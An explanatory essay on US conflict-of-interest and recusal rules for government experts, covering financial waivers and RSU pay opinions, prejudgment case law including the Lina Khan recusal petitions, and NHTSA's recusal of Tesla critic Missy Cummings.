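Recusal means not taking part. An official who finds that an assignment affects her shares should tell whoever assigned it. She can also tell her colleagues, so that they don't bring her into the matter by accident. She usually doesn't have to put her recusal in writing, although her agency or an ethics agreement may require it. She can't hand the work to a subordinate and then direct it, because active supervision counts as taking part.

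Because recusal is informal, it is quick and easy, but outsiders have little to check. Recusal can also deprive an agency of the knowledge it hired the expert for. If Ruth is the only person at the institute who knows how Anthropic builds its safeguards, her recusal weakens the institute's tests of Anthropic more than its tests of other companies.

### Waivers

The statute provides two kinds of individual waiver. Any official can seek the general kind by describing the matter and fully disclosing her interest to the official responsible for her appointment. Before she takes part, that official must decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of her work.

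The other kind of waiver is only for special government employees on advisory committees. The official responsible for the appointment certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. An expert who is hard enough to replace can therefore serve despite a serious conflict. The FDA has used these waivers for members of its expert panels. The general waiver has no such balancing test, so an official's rare skills are not supposed to excuse a substantial financial interest.

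In both cases, the person who grants the waiver is usually the one who wanted the expert, or someone acting for them. The public can ask for a copy of the waiver, though the agency can withhold some of the information.

Agencies issued more than 250 conflict-of-interest waivers between President Trump's return to office and the publication of NOTUS's *‘Huge Red Flag’*. The article describes a waiver for an official in the SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, whose shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft made up 10% of the official's assets outside real estate. The official expected to demand records from the companies during an investigation into someone else, and the waiver covered only such requests.

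Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told NOTUS that the official should have sold the shares or left the work to someone else. The waiver is easier to defend than he suggests, because a company that hands over a user's records usually has little to gain or lose. But the SEC blacked out the official's name and job title, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the waiver matched the official's work.

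The best-known waivers in AI policy went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee and kept his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and Craft had already sold more than $200 million of digital assets, of which at least $85 million was his. In both cases, the White House judged that his remaining interests were not substantial enough to affect his work.

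In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. It argued that his policies could help many of them and that his disclosures did not show what the remaining stakes were worth. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said his team had already rebutted its accusations in detail. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees and that the job had cost him money.

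The number of investments doesn't settle the argument, because 449 tiny stakes could matter less than a single large one. The sales count in Sacks's favour. But officials who grant waivers often consider a holding as a share of the person's wealth, which favours the very rich. For someone with $500 million, a holding worth 1% of their wealth is $5 million, about sixty times the value of Ruth's shares at the offer price. The public also had to rely on the White House's statement that the remaining interests were small.

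### Outside pay and the March 2026 opinion

Section 209 of the same title makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to accept a salary, or an addition to her salary, from anyone other than the government as payment for her government work. Making such a payment is also a crime. The section does not apply to special government employees or to people who serve without pay, so Sacks could legally have kept an outside income. It does apply to the full-time managers whom the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wanted to borrow from companies for the Tech Force.

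Many of those managers have restricted stock units (RSUs), promises of shares that vest in instalments while the manager remains with the company. A manager on unpaid leave is still an employee, so his units can keep vesting while he works for the government. If the vesting counted as pay for government work, both he and his employer would be breaking the law.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) that nearly everyone the government would want to recruit from companies has this kind of pay, and that asking them to give it up would be unworkable. OPM asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether the managers could keep their units. The office advised informally in February 2026 that they could, and explained why on 3 March in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt of Standardized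 Restricted* (2026).

It worked from facts OPM supplied about an imaginary "Company A", a large, publicly traded technology company with many lines of business and some government contracts. In December 2024, before any talk of the Tech Force, Company A awards an employee RSUs that vest every quarter for three years, on the sole condition that he stays employed there. In January 2026 he takes unpaid leave to work for a federal agency for 12 months.

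If he had 1,200 units, for example, 100 would vest each quarter, so 400 would vest during his year in government. At $100 a share, he would receive $40,000 of stock on top of his federal salary.

For the payment to be illegal, there has to be an "intentional, direct link" between it and the government work. The office uses six factors to look for one:

1. Does the company have substantial dealings with the agency? Company A has a contract with it, but the office thought the contract was unlikely to be a large part of either one's business.
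2. Can the employee influence the agency on the company's behalf? Probably not, since OPM said he would work at GS-14 on separate technical projects, would not make policy and would recuse himself from matters affecting Company A.
3. Does the company say that it is paying for government service? OPM said companies would expressly deny this. The office gives such statements little weight.
4. Do the circumstances suggest another motive? RSUs reward past work and encourage people to stay with the company.
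5. Do people outside government get the same benefit? The units also vest during medical, parental and other leave.
6. Does the payment depend on government service? Company A fixed the amounts and dates in December 2024.

The office concluded that vesting on these terms does not generally violate section 209. It relied partly on its 1976 advice about White House Fellows, professionals who spend a year working in government. A company could count that year towards a fellow's seniority, which could mean longer holidays later, but generally could not give the fellow several weeks' paid holiday for the year itself. The office called RSUs "a closer question" because they are worth money straight away, but grouped them with seniority.

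That seems a reasonable reading of section 209. The employee would get the same shares on the same dates if he spent the year on parental leave. The reading would be harder to defend if Company A had chosen him for the programme and then awarded him extra shares. The office warned that it could not say how it would treat such an award, and told OPM to make sure companies decide on discretionary awards before they nominate people. It also warned against giving better benefits, such as longer health insurance, to staff who take leave for government work than to those who take leave for other jobs.

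Kupor stressed that the opinion binds the executive branch, but it approves a general arrangement, not any particular company's plan. It does not cover top executives' complicated pay packages or RSUs from start-ups, which may grant them to save cash on salaries rather than to retain staff. OpenAI, one of the Tech Force's partners, was not publicly traded when the office wrote the opinion, so it did not match Company A, but it was not a typical start-up either.

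The most important omission is section 208. OPM told the office to assume that managers would stay out of any matter affecting their own company, and the office did not examine whether they could do so.

### Whether recusal can work for AI advisers

Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer who said that the Bush administration would have refused such an arrangement, focused on that assumption. He told Nextgov/FCW that the financial conflicts covered by section 208 are "where the danger is". In his view, an AI adviser who owns AI shares would have conflicts so often that an ethics lawyer would have to "babysit" him. Michael Fallings, a lawyer who represents public employees, said that some ethical problems might not emerge until the managers had started work.

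OPM's spokesperson said, correctly, that the opinion gave "much-needed clarity on the treatment of deferred compensation", but the statement didn't address Painter's question about the work the managers would do.

The details of section 208 support him. A manager on leave is still his company's employee, so selling his shares would not free him to work on matters affecting it. The exemptions for small holdings wouldn't either, because they cover shares and not jobs. They probably don't cover his unvested RSUs, since the regulations define a security to include common stock but not a promise of stock.

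A professor on leave from a university has more freedom, because the regulations let her work on general rules that affect her university if they affect similar institutions in the same way. Company employees get a similar exemption only if they are special government employees on advisory committees, and it doesn't cover their shares. A full-time manager on leave from OpenAI would therefore need a waiver to help write a testing standard that affected OpenAI's finances. A computer scientist on leave from Berkeley with no AI investments could probably work on the same standard without one.

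### The complaint about Kupor's shares

On 21 August 2026 the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked OPM's inspector general to investigate whether Kupor had broken section 208 or the rule on impartiality. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) concerns his shares in Robinhood, a stock-trading company and Tech Force partner.

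In a December 2025 interview, Kupor named Robinhood as one of the partners. In June 2026 he reported selling Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. CREW alleges that he was therefore promoting the company while he had a financial interest in it. It also asked what part he played in choosing the partners and whether he sought advice from ethics officials.

An OPM spokesperson said the ethics review during Kupor's confirmation had not required him to sell the shares, "since OPM has no financial relationship with [the] company". In his ethics agreement, Kupor did not mention selling them but acknowledged his general duty to stay out of matters affecting his investments.

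The spokesperson's answer explains why Kupor kept the shares but does not resolve the complaint. Section 208 can apply even if an agency pays a company nothing. His holding was also more than a hundred times the $15,000 limit, so he could not have relied on the exemption for small holdings.

CREW would still have to show that Kupor took a substantial part in choosing or promoting Robinhood, and that this had a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances. The effect may be hard to show. Partners get publicity and access to recruits, but it is hard to say whether that makes a measurable difference to a company of Robinhood's size. The law requires only a real possibility of an effect, even a small one, so the answer may depend on what the partnership gave Robinhood and what Kupor did to arrange it.

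## When an expert's opinions count as disqualifying bias

Since an official can't sell her opinions, the most she could do is promise to ignore them, and nobody could check whether she did.

Opinions also differ from shares because people can form them by studying the evidence. An official learns nothing about whether a model is safe by owning shares in Halden, its imaginary developer. A belief that Halden's tests are poor may be a prejudice, but it may also be a good engineer's conclusion after reading them. An agency that turned away everyone with such beliefs would lose many of the people who had read the tests.

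A strict rule against published opinions would also favour people who had kept quiet. Company engineers rarely criticise their employers in public, while academics and campaigners publish as part of their jobs. The rule would therefore mainly affect the industry's critics, much as strict rules about shares mainly affect people from the industry.

US law restricts officials' relationships in some detail, but it restricts their opinions mainly when an official has prejudged something they have to decide.

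### The impartiality rule

Section 2635.502 of the federal ethics regulations deals with appearances of partiality. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), an official should normally stay out of a matter if someone with whom she has a "covered relationship" is a party to it or represents a party, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. The same applies if the matter is likely to affect the finances of someone in her household.

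An official has a covered relationship with close relatives, business contacts, the employers of a spouse, parent or child, and any employer she has left within the past year. She also has one with any organisation in which she actively participates, for example as a spokesperson, but not with a campaign group to which she only pays dues.

The rule covers only matters that involve specific parties. These include pending cases and permits but not general rulemaking, according to the CDC's staff guidance, *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*.

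If Ruth, the engineer who left Anthropic for the US AI institute, had sold all her shares, Section 208 would no longer stop her from testing Anthropic's models. The impartiality rule probably still would, until a year after she resigned from the company. But she could help write a testing standard for all developers from her first day at the institute.

Her agency could also authorise her to test Anthropic's models sooner, if the government's interest in her taking part outweighed the concern about appearances. The ethics official who decides this can consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion she would have and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else, but not her reputation for honesty. In one of the regulations' examples, the Securities and Exchange Commission hires someone from a brokerage it is investigating for insider trading. The agency may have to keep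 him off the investigation, but it might let him review one of the firm's routine filings.

Tomas, who campaigned against Halden for three years, would have less trouble with this rule. His covered relationship is with his old campaign group, not Halden, and it lasts a year. The rule would keep him out of a Halden decision only if the group were a party to it or represented a party. A note to the rule says that nothing in the rule suggests employees should step aside because of their "political, religious, or moral views".

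Under a looser clause, officials should consider any other circumstances that might raise doubts about their impartiality. The regulations give the example of a defence official testing a jet engine made by a division that his lifelong best friend runs. Companies have tried to use this clause against officials because of their opinions, but the rule requires recusal only for household finances and covered relationships.

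### Deciding a case and making a rule

Companies can also argue that an official's prejudgment violates their constitutional right to due process. How much they have to prove depends on what the official is doing.

In the 1960s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and anticompetitive mergers, accused a Washington trade school called Cinderella of misleading advertising, including falsely claiming that its courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. After sixteen days of hearings with 52 witnesses, a hearing examiner dismissed all the charges, and the FTC's staff appealed to the commissioners.

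While that appeal was pending, the FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech urging newspapers to be more selective about the advertisements they accepted. One of his examples was an advertisement for "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". Seven months later, he and his colleagues reversed the examiner on six of the thirteen charges.

In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1970), a federal appeals court threw out the commissioners' decision and told them to reconsider the case without Dixon. The court's test disqualifies an official if an impartial observer could think that he had prejudged, even partly, both the facts and the law. Dixon had not named the school in his speech, but the court thought the timing connected the speech to the case. The commission would have had a majority without his vote, but the court reasoned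 that nobody can measure one member's influence on the others. Judge Tamm, who wrote the opinion, also worried that an official who has taken a public position may find it hard to change his mind when he reads the evidence.

Nine years later Tamm wrote the opinion that limited this test. In November 1977 another FTC chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had said in a speech that advertisers exploit children's inexperience and that advertising aimed at children might be deceptive. Five months later the FTC proposed restricting such advertising. Trade associations persuaded a lower court to disqualify Pertschuk under the Cinderella test.

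The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). Because the FTC was making a general rule, the challengers had to offer clear and convincing evidence that Pertschuk had "an unalterably closed mind on matters critical to the disposition" of the proceeding, and they had not done so.

The court reasoned that deciding a case and making a rule are different jobs. An official deciding a case has to establish what a particular party did, and that party is entitled to someone who has not already decided. An official making a rule predicts effects and chooses a policy, much as a legislator does. She can't do that well without discussing the policy in public, and she will usually have to say what she thinks the facts are.

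The same remark can therefore disqualify an official from a case but not from a rulemaking. Suppose Tomas works for an agency that decides cases and writes rules, and he makes each of these remarks while the matter is pending.

| Tomas's remark | Deciding whether Halden may release a model | Making a testing rule for all developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Developers should test models before release" | Can take part | Can take part |
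| "Halden faked its safety tests" | Probably disqualified | Probably can take part |
| "My mind is made up, and no evidence will change my vote" | Disqualified | Disqualified |

Whether Halden faked its tests could be the main factual question in the case. For the rule, it is one piece of background about the industry, and Tomas could believe that Halden faked them while remaining open to argument about what the rule should require.

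The two standards probably matter little at the US AI institute because it doesn't decide such cases or make binding rules. People who object to its appointees' opinions have to make their case to politicians and the press instead.

### Amazon and Facebook against Lina Khan

Lina Khan became chair of the FTC on 15 June 2021. She was known for a 2017 article arguing that US competition law was failing to restrain Amazon. She had also been legal director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and a lawyer for a House subcommittee that investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google.

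On 30 June 2021, Amazon asked for FTC Chair Lina Khan to be recused from every antitrust enforcement decision affecting it because she appeared to have "already made up her mind about many material facts", according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wants FTC Chair Khan Recused Over Past Criticism* (2021). A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Ridiculous': Amazon Derided for Calling on Lina Khan to Recuse* (2021) suspected that Amazon filed the petition partly to deter potential public servants from criticising monopolists. Khan stayed in charge, and in 2023 she voted with her colleagues to sue Amazon.

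Facebook filed a petition two weeks after Amazon's, and it had plenty of evidence. Wilson, the FTC's Republican commissioner, collected Khan's remarks in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, written during a later round of the dispute. In November 2017, Khan had signed a letter urging the FTC to prohibit mergers between Facebook and potential competitors or other promising new products. In May 2018, she told an interviewer that if Facebook announced another acquisition, she hoped the FTC would "look at that very closely and block it".

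The FTC rejected the petition on procedural grounds, because it had no proceeding of its own pending against Facebook. Its antitrust lawsuit against the company was in federal court, where Khan and two other commissioners voted in August 2021 to file a revised complaint. Facebook asked the court to dismiss the complaint, partly because Khan had voted to file it.

In January 2022, Judge James Boasberg rejected Facebook's argument that Khan should have recused herself. According to MLex's *Big Tech push to get Khan, Kanter recused takes hit*, he found that the earlier precedents didn't apply because they concerned an official "adjudicating the merits of a case, not authorizing the filing of one". Khan had acted more like a prosecutor, who must not act from improper motives but doesn't have to be as neutral as a judge. Boasberg found no sign that she disliked Facebook for any reason beyond her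 views on antitrust law. He also thought it natural for presidents to choose agency heads partly for their views.

The next dispute was closer to Cinderella's. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, wanted to buy Within, which made a fitness app for virtual reality headsets. In its *Petition for Recusal*, filed in July 2022, Meta asked Khan to stay out of any decision about the merger. In August the FTC began an in-house trial to block it. The commissioners would hear any appeal from that trial, so Khan might have to act as a judge.

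At the FTC, a challenged commissioner first decides whether to step aside. If she declines, the others vote. Fortune (2023) reported that Khan declined and the other commissioners backed her 2–1.

The majority set out its reasons in the FTC's *Order Denying Petition for Recusal*. Khan had made the disputed statements before she joined the agency and before the Within deal existed. Most were about social networking, while the trial would focus on competition between virtual reality fitness apps. The FTC had also left several other Meta acquisitions unchallenged since she became chair, which suggested that she had no fixed plan to block them all. The majority added that the president had chosen her for her expertise, which the agency would lose if she stepped aside.

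Wilson replied that Boasberg had ruled on Khan in her role as a prosecutor, not as a judge. She also argued that the majority had taken a stricter test, whether a mind is "irrevocably closed", from cases about officials' general views on law and policy. She thought Khan's statements went further than Dixon's. Dixon had mentioned one kind of advertisement among several, while Khan had named the company and called for its future acquisitions to be blocked. In December 2020 Khan had also written on Twitter that Facebook was "now following this playbook in the virtual reality space" and that enforcers should prevent a repeat. Wilson saw no evidence that Khan had ever considered the unchallenged acquisitions and decided to let them through.

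Wilson was probably right that the Cinderella test should decide the matter, but it is less clear whether Khan failed it. Her remark about blocking Facebook's next acquisition, whatever it was, is hard to describe as a general view about antitrust law. But she made it four years before this deal, as a campaigner, and she doesn't seem to have said anything about fitness apps. The majority's weakest argument was that Meta had effectively become a different company by changing its name and its focus.

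No court settled the question. A federal judge refused to block the merger the same week the commissioners ruled, and the FTC later dropped the case.

In June 2023, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023) revealed that the FTC's top ethics official, Lorielle Pankey, had recommended that Khan step aside. Pankey made the recommendation in an August 2022 memo to Wilson, according to The Washington Times (2023). She concluded that Khan would not break the ethics rules by taking part, but that Khan's acting as an adjudicator raised "a reasonable appearance concern." She left the decision to Khan.

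Brown (2023), in *FTC Chair Lina Khan Ignored Ethics Official's Advice About Meta Case*, noted that Khan had told a House hearing she had consistently followed the official's advice. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the memo, even though the advice was not binding.

Two weeks later, the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, asked the FTC's inspector general to investigate Pankey herself over her Meta stock, in *Letter To IG Katsaros on DAEO Pankey* (2023). Her latest financial disclosure listed between $15,001 and $50,000 of Meta shares, and she had owned some since at least 2019. That range starts one dollar above the small-holding limit for matters in which the company is a party. The FTC stood by her, according to Konnath's *FTC Backs Ethics Chief Who Owned Meta Stock During Probe* (2023).

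Section 208 requires a direct and predictable effect on Meta's finances, and it is debatable whether non-binding advice about one commissioner could have one. The ethics official's shares don't show that her advice was wrong, because anyone can check it against what Khan had said. But an official advising on appearances should probably have considered how her own holding would look.

### Are strong views a conflict of interest?

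The argument over Khan's opinions had gone on for two years before Pankey's shares made the news. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, who study bias in health research, had warned in a 2016 article in PLOS Biology that worrying about people's views could draw attention away from their money. They were responding to a growing habit in medicine of calling strong views "intellectual conflicts of interest". The case for doing so runs roughly as follows:

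1. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment.
2. An expert who has publicly defended a position has an interest in being proved right.
3. That interest can distort her judgment as badly as money can.
4. Agencies should therefore treat her position as a conflict, and require her to disclose it and, in serious cases, to step aside.

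The first premise is close to the Institute of Medicine's definition. The second is hard to deny, and Tamm's worry that a public statement would entrench an official is a version of it.

The third premise is plausible for some people, but there is little evidence that it holds in general. Bero and Grundy could cite a large body of research showing that commercial funding biases studies at every stage. Nobody has comparable evidence about beliefs, partly because they are hard to measure.

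Bero and Grundy object mainly to the conclusion. Everyone who knows a subject has interests in the broad sense, including beliefs, loyalties and a reputation, but Bero and Grundy think it is a mistake to call all of these interests conflicts. Doing so would blur the concept, and an expert who takes a company's money could reply that her critics are conflicted too.

Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth made the best published reply in the Journal of Medical Ethics in 2018. They argued that financial and non-financial conflicts are not meaningfully distinct in concept and differ little in practice. The two also often occur together. A researcher who becomes famous for a theory may win grants and speaking fees because of it, so she would lose money as well as pride if it failed. In their view, an influence shouldn't be ignored because it is hard to measure.

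This is a good argument that opinions can do harm, but it is less convincing as a case for treating opinions and shares alike, because the remedies work differently. An official can sell her shares and keep all her knowledge, but if she steps aside from everything she has a view on, she may have to leave the subjects she knows best. An agency can usually do more about strong opinions by putting people who disagree on the same team and requiring them to give written reasons. Recusal is still available for the rarer official who has already decided a particular case.

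### Telling a sound objection from a tactical one

Companies and campaign groups usually object to appointees they expect to rule against them. Their objections can still be valid, so it is more useful to examine the objection than the motive.

The less an objection to an expert's views is tied to a specific matter, the more it resembles a complaint that someone with those views got the job. Meta's 2022 petition concerned one merger and quoted remarks about Facebook's acquisitions, so the commissioners could compare those remarks with the case. Amazon's petition covered every antitrust decision about the company. Complaints about the AI researcher Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI institute were broader still, because they mostly concerned his general outlook on AI risk.

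One test of a bias objection is whether the objector would apply the same standard to a sympathetic appointee. Amazon would probably not have sought the recusal of a chair who had written that its low prices proved it harmless. Khan's defenders can ask whether they would have accepted a chair who had urged the FTC to approve every Facebook acquisition. An objector can show consistency by proposing a rule that binds everyone, as NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, did in its *Petition for Commissioner Recusal Rules* (2022). The timing suggests that NetChoice had Khan in mind, but such rules would also have applied to commissioners its members liked.

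A narrower remedy may be enough. In the Within case, Khan could have stayed out of the in-house trial while continuing to vote on lawsuits and general rules. Pankey's concern was about Khan as an adjudicator, and three other commissioners could have heard an appeal. Less senior staff are easier to reassign. A note to the ethics regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets supervisors give work to someone else over concerns about appearances, even where the impartiality rule doesn't apply. The road safety regulator NHTSA chose a narrow remedy for Missy Cummings, an academic critic of Tesla, who agreed to stay out of matters involving the company.

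An objector who would accept a narrow remedy, such as recusal from one company's affairs, is probably worried about the decision, while one who insists on removing the appointee may mainly want someone else in the job. But recusal is a narrow remedy only if the agency has enough other work. At an agency that oversees three or four large developers, recusal from one company's affairs could take away a large part of an AI expert's job.

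## NHTSA: a critic of Tesla recused, then cuts under Tesla's chief executive

Missy Cummings studies what goes wrong when people share control with a machine. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalled that about one person a month died during her three years flying F-18 fighters for the US Navy, and she blamed problems between pilots and their aircraft's computers. She later became an engineering professor at Duke University and ran its Humans and Autonomy Laboratory.

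Her subject is central to the safety of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. A regulator therefore has to assess how drivers behave as well as how the software performs. The same is true of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which needs a driver's supervision despite its name.

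Cummings had researched the limits of the driver-monitoring system in Tesla's Model 3 (McFarland, 2021, *Tesla fan attacks on government’s new safety advisor are ‘calculated,’ says head*). She thought Tesla should restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. She also wanted the government to regulate driver-assistance systems, which it had never done. Autoblog's *Elon Musk's worst nightmare* (2023) quotes her warning that Tesla's cars showed "variable and often unsafe behaviors".

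She was blunter on Twitter, where in 2018 she asked NHTSA "how many more people have to die" using Autopilot before the agency did its job, according to the fan site Tesla Oracle's *Tesla skeptic Missy Cummings is appointed as a senior NHTSA safety adviser*. In a March 2020 tweet reproduced in Bloomberg News' *Tesla Concerned About NHTSA’s Safety Pick* (2021), she wrote that there was "NO WAY" Tesla would have a viable robotaxi service that year and that her lab's experiments showed Autopilot was nowhere near ready.

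### The campaign against her appointment

NHTSA chose Cummings as its senior adviser for safety in October 2021. The encyclopedia entry *Missy Cummings* describes the job as a temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow university staff. At the time, NHTSA was investigating at least 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles.

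Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote of Cummings on Twitter on 19 October, "Objectively, her track record is extremely biased against Tesla." He didn't explain why. Cummings replied that she would be happy to talk to him at any time, but he did not respond.

A group called Autopilot Users for Progress started a petition asking the government to review the appointment for "conflict of interest and bias". It had nearly 10,000 signatures by the next afternoon and more than 28,000 within a week. It had passed 35,000 when Change.org removed it, after Cummings's lawyers threatened to sue for defamation, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Removes Safety Advisor ‘Missy’ Cummings from Tesla-Related Matters* (2022).

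Cummings also received death threats. Someone impersonated her on Twitter, and Musk replied to the impersonator, drawing his 61 million followers' attention to the account. When Twitter declined to remove the fake account, she deleted her own. Autoblog reports that she hired personal security and posted the worst threats on LinkedIn.

NHTSA said it was "delighted to welcome" her, and Pete Buttigieg, the transportation secretary, defended her appointment. Jennifer Homendy defended her most forcefully, calling the attacks "a calculated attempt to distract from the real safety issues". Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. But she had her own dispute with Tesla. McFarland reported that she had written to the company a day earlier because it had not acted on the board's recommendations about Autopilot. Five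 other carmakers had responded to the recommendations they received.

### A board seat and a record of opinions

The petition's two complaints, conflict of interest and bias, need different remedies.

The conflict of interest came from Veoneer, a Swedish supplier of driver-assistance equipment. Cummings sat on its board and, according to Electrek, owned shares in it. Veoneer promoted lidar, a laser sensor that Musk considers unnecessary for self-driving cars. Hetzner (2021) pointed out in *Tesla bulls—and Elon Musk, too—are in open revolt against Biden’s* that Veoneer's annual report named Tesla as a possible competitor.

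This was a real financial conflict, though perhaps a smaller one in Tesla's case than her critics assumed. If NHTSA found Autopilot unsafe, Veoneer would gain only if carmakers or buyers then turned to its products. A rule requiring every carmaker to fit better sensors would have helped Veoneer much more directly. If Cummings had kept the seat and the shares, she might have had to stay out of work on general rules that she was well qualified to advise on.

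It was also easy to fix. Veoneer's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission, shows that she resigned from the board on 25 October, effective 1 November, to take the NHTSA job. The form doesn't show what happened to her shares, but Veoneer was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so she could have sold them without much trouble.

Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary “Missy” Cummings ordered to recuse herself from* later reported, without giving a source, that Veoneer had paid her a $400,000 salary. It also reported that Veoneer's website still listed her on its board page, but the filing shows that the page was out of date. The filing does not mention her pay, but it describes her as a member of the board and its audit committee, so any payment would normally have been a director's fee, not a salary.

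Leaving Veoneer did not change her opinions. Her 2020 tweet is weak evidence of bias. She was reporting her own lab's results, and her forecast was right, since Tesla was still preparing to launch a robotaxi service in 2025. Some of Musk's supporters also complained that she followed investors who were betting against Tesla, but that is also weak evidence of how she would interpret crash data.

The 2018 tweet gives the objection more support. In it, Cummings had suggested that Autopilot was killing people and that NHTSA was failing to stop it, and three years later the agency was investigating whether Autopilot was defective. The courts' strict test for prejudgment probably did not apply, because she would only be advising on that question and the investigation resembled a prosecution more than a trial. But a reasonable outsider could have doubted that she would readily find Autopilot safe.

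### The recusal and what it cost

In January 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that NHTSA had ordered Cummings to stay out of all matters involving Tesla. Tesla North and Drive Tesla Canada both reported that the Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, confirmed this. She had been at the agency for about ten weeks.

Neither account gives the department's reasons. Autoblog attributes the order to pressure from Tesla, while Drive Tesla Canada says it is unclear whether the petition made any difference. The ethics rules probably did not require a recusal, because Cummings's recent employers were Duke and Veoneer, but they allowed the agency to order one for the sake of appearances.

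The Journal also reported that a lawyer for Tesla had told the law firm Cooley to dismiss one of its lawyers or lose Tesla's business. The Cooley lawyer had interviewed Musk while working for the Securities and Exchange Commission, during its 2018 investigation of him. Cooley refused, and Tesla began to replace the firm in several cases. If the report is accurate, Tesla was willing to retaliate against individual officials who had opposed it, but that doesn't mean the complaint about Cummings was baseless.

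The order covered a large part of her subject. Companies reported 392 crashes of cars with automated driving features between July 2021 and May 2022, and 273 of them (about 70%) involved Teslas (Bove, 2023, *An engineering professor warned that people trust self-driving technology so much it’s*). An adviser on driver assistance would therefore have to deal with Tesla more often than any other company. The counts don't show that Teslas were more dangerous, because they aren't adjusted for how many such cars each company had on the road.

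Cummings still did some work that touched on Tesla. She said in George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla’s Autopilot, Mason professor Missy Cummings isn’t afraid to* (2023) that she had personally analysed all of NHTSA's crash data. Perhaps the order did not cover industry-wide research, or she did the work before it was issued.

The investigation of Autopilot continued without her. NHTSA escalated and expanded it in June 2022 (Hetzner, 2022, *Elon Musk’s regulatory woes mount as U.S. moves closer to recalling Tesla’s*). In February 2023, Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars with Full Self-Driving. That December, under pressure from the agency, it recalled 2 million cars because Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers paid attention, according to the Associated Press' *Departing US road safety chief says agency has the people and knowhow*.

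NHTSA then began to doubt that Tesla's remedy worked. According to Michigan Public (2024), it sent the company an 18-page letter in May 2024 to ask how Tesla had used the science of human behaviour in designing Autopilot and in testing the recall's effectiveness. The agency also asked for a list of every job involved in evaluating human behaviour, with the workers' qualifications.

These questions concern Cummings's specialty, and she had left the agency more than a year earlier. The recalls show that NHTSA could act against Tesla without her. If she had been involved, the agency might have examined drivers' part in the problem sooner or demanded a better remedy, but nobody can know that.

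A narrower recusal order would probably have served NHTSA better. The agency could have kept her out of the decision on whether Autopilot was defective while letting her draft technical questions for colleagues to check. Her opinion of Tesla would not make a good question about driver attention less useful.

### What Cummings has said since

Cummings moved to George Mason University, where she now directs a centre for autonomy and robotics. In February 2023 she told the university that she was "not anti-Tesla" and that Teslas were great cars apart from Autopilot. She opposed hands-free driving in any car with driver assistance, including those from Ford and General Motors. She said her analysis of NHTSA's data showed that people who crashed in cars with these features were more likely to suffer serious injury or death. That comparison covers only cars that crashed, so it doesn't show how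 often the features cause or prevent crashes.

Later that year, in a paper that Autoblog discussed, she estimated that Waymo's robotaxis had four times as many non-fatal crashes as human drivers, and Cruise's had eight times as many. Both companies said she had underestimated how often people crash. Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the truth lay between her figures and Cruise's.

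Later evidence mostly goes against her estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) cites industry reviews of about 7 million miles of highly automated driving, which found 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than with human drivers. The comparison is imperfect because companies produced the reviews and the robotaxis ran only in limited areas, but the gap between that result and hers is too large to ignore.

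In September 2026 she told Physics Today that features such as automatic braking and blind-spot warnings are "must-haves", but systems that steer and overtake for the driver are not. Her team had driven cars in automatic mode towards an inflatable dummy a couple of hundred times at 40 miles an hour. They found that one system on the market, which she did not name, could not reliably detect a pedestrian.

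She has criticised Waymo and Cruise at least as harshly as Tesla, and she praises Tesla's cars, which makes a grudge against Tesla in particular less likely. Her record also suggests that she leans towards scepticism about automated driving in general.

### Musk's cost-cutting team at NHTSA

In early 2025, three years after NHTSA recused Cummings from Tesla matters, Musk gained influence over the agency's staffing. He was the public face of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, while still running Tesla. The White House said he did not officially lead the team, which Quartz found hard to reconcile with President Trump's comments. According to *Musk’s DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency overseeing* (Condon, 2025), Musk had accused NHTSA of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls.

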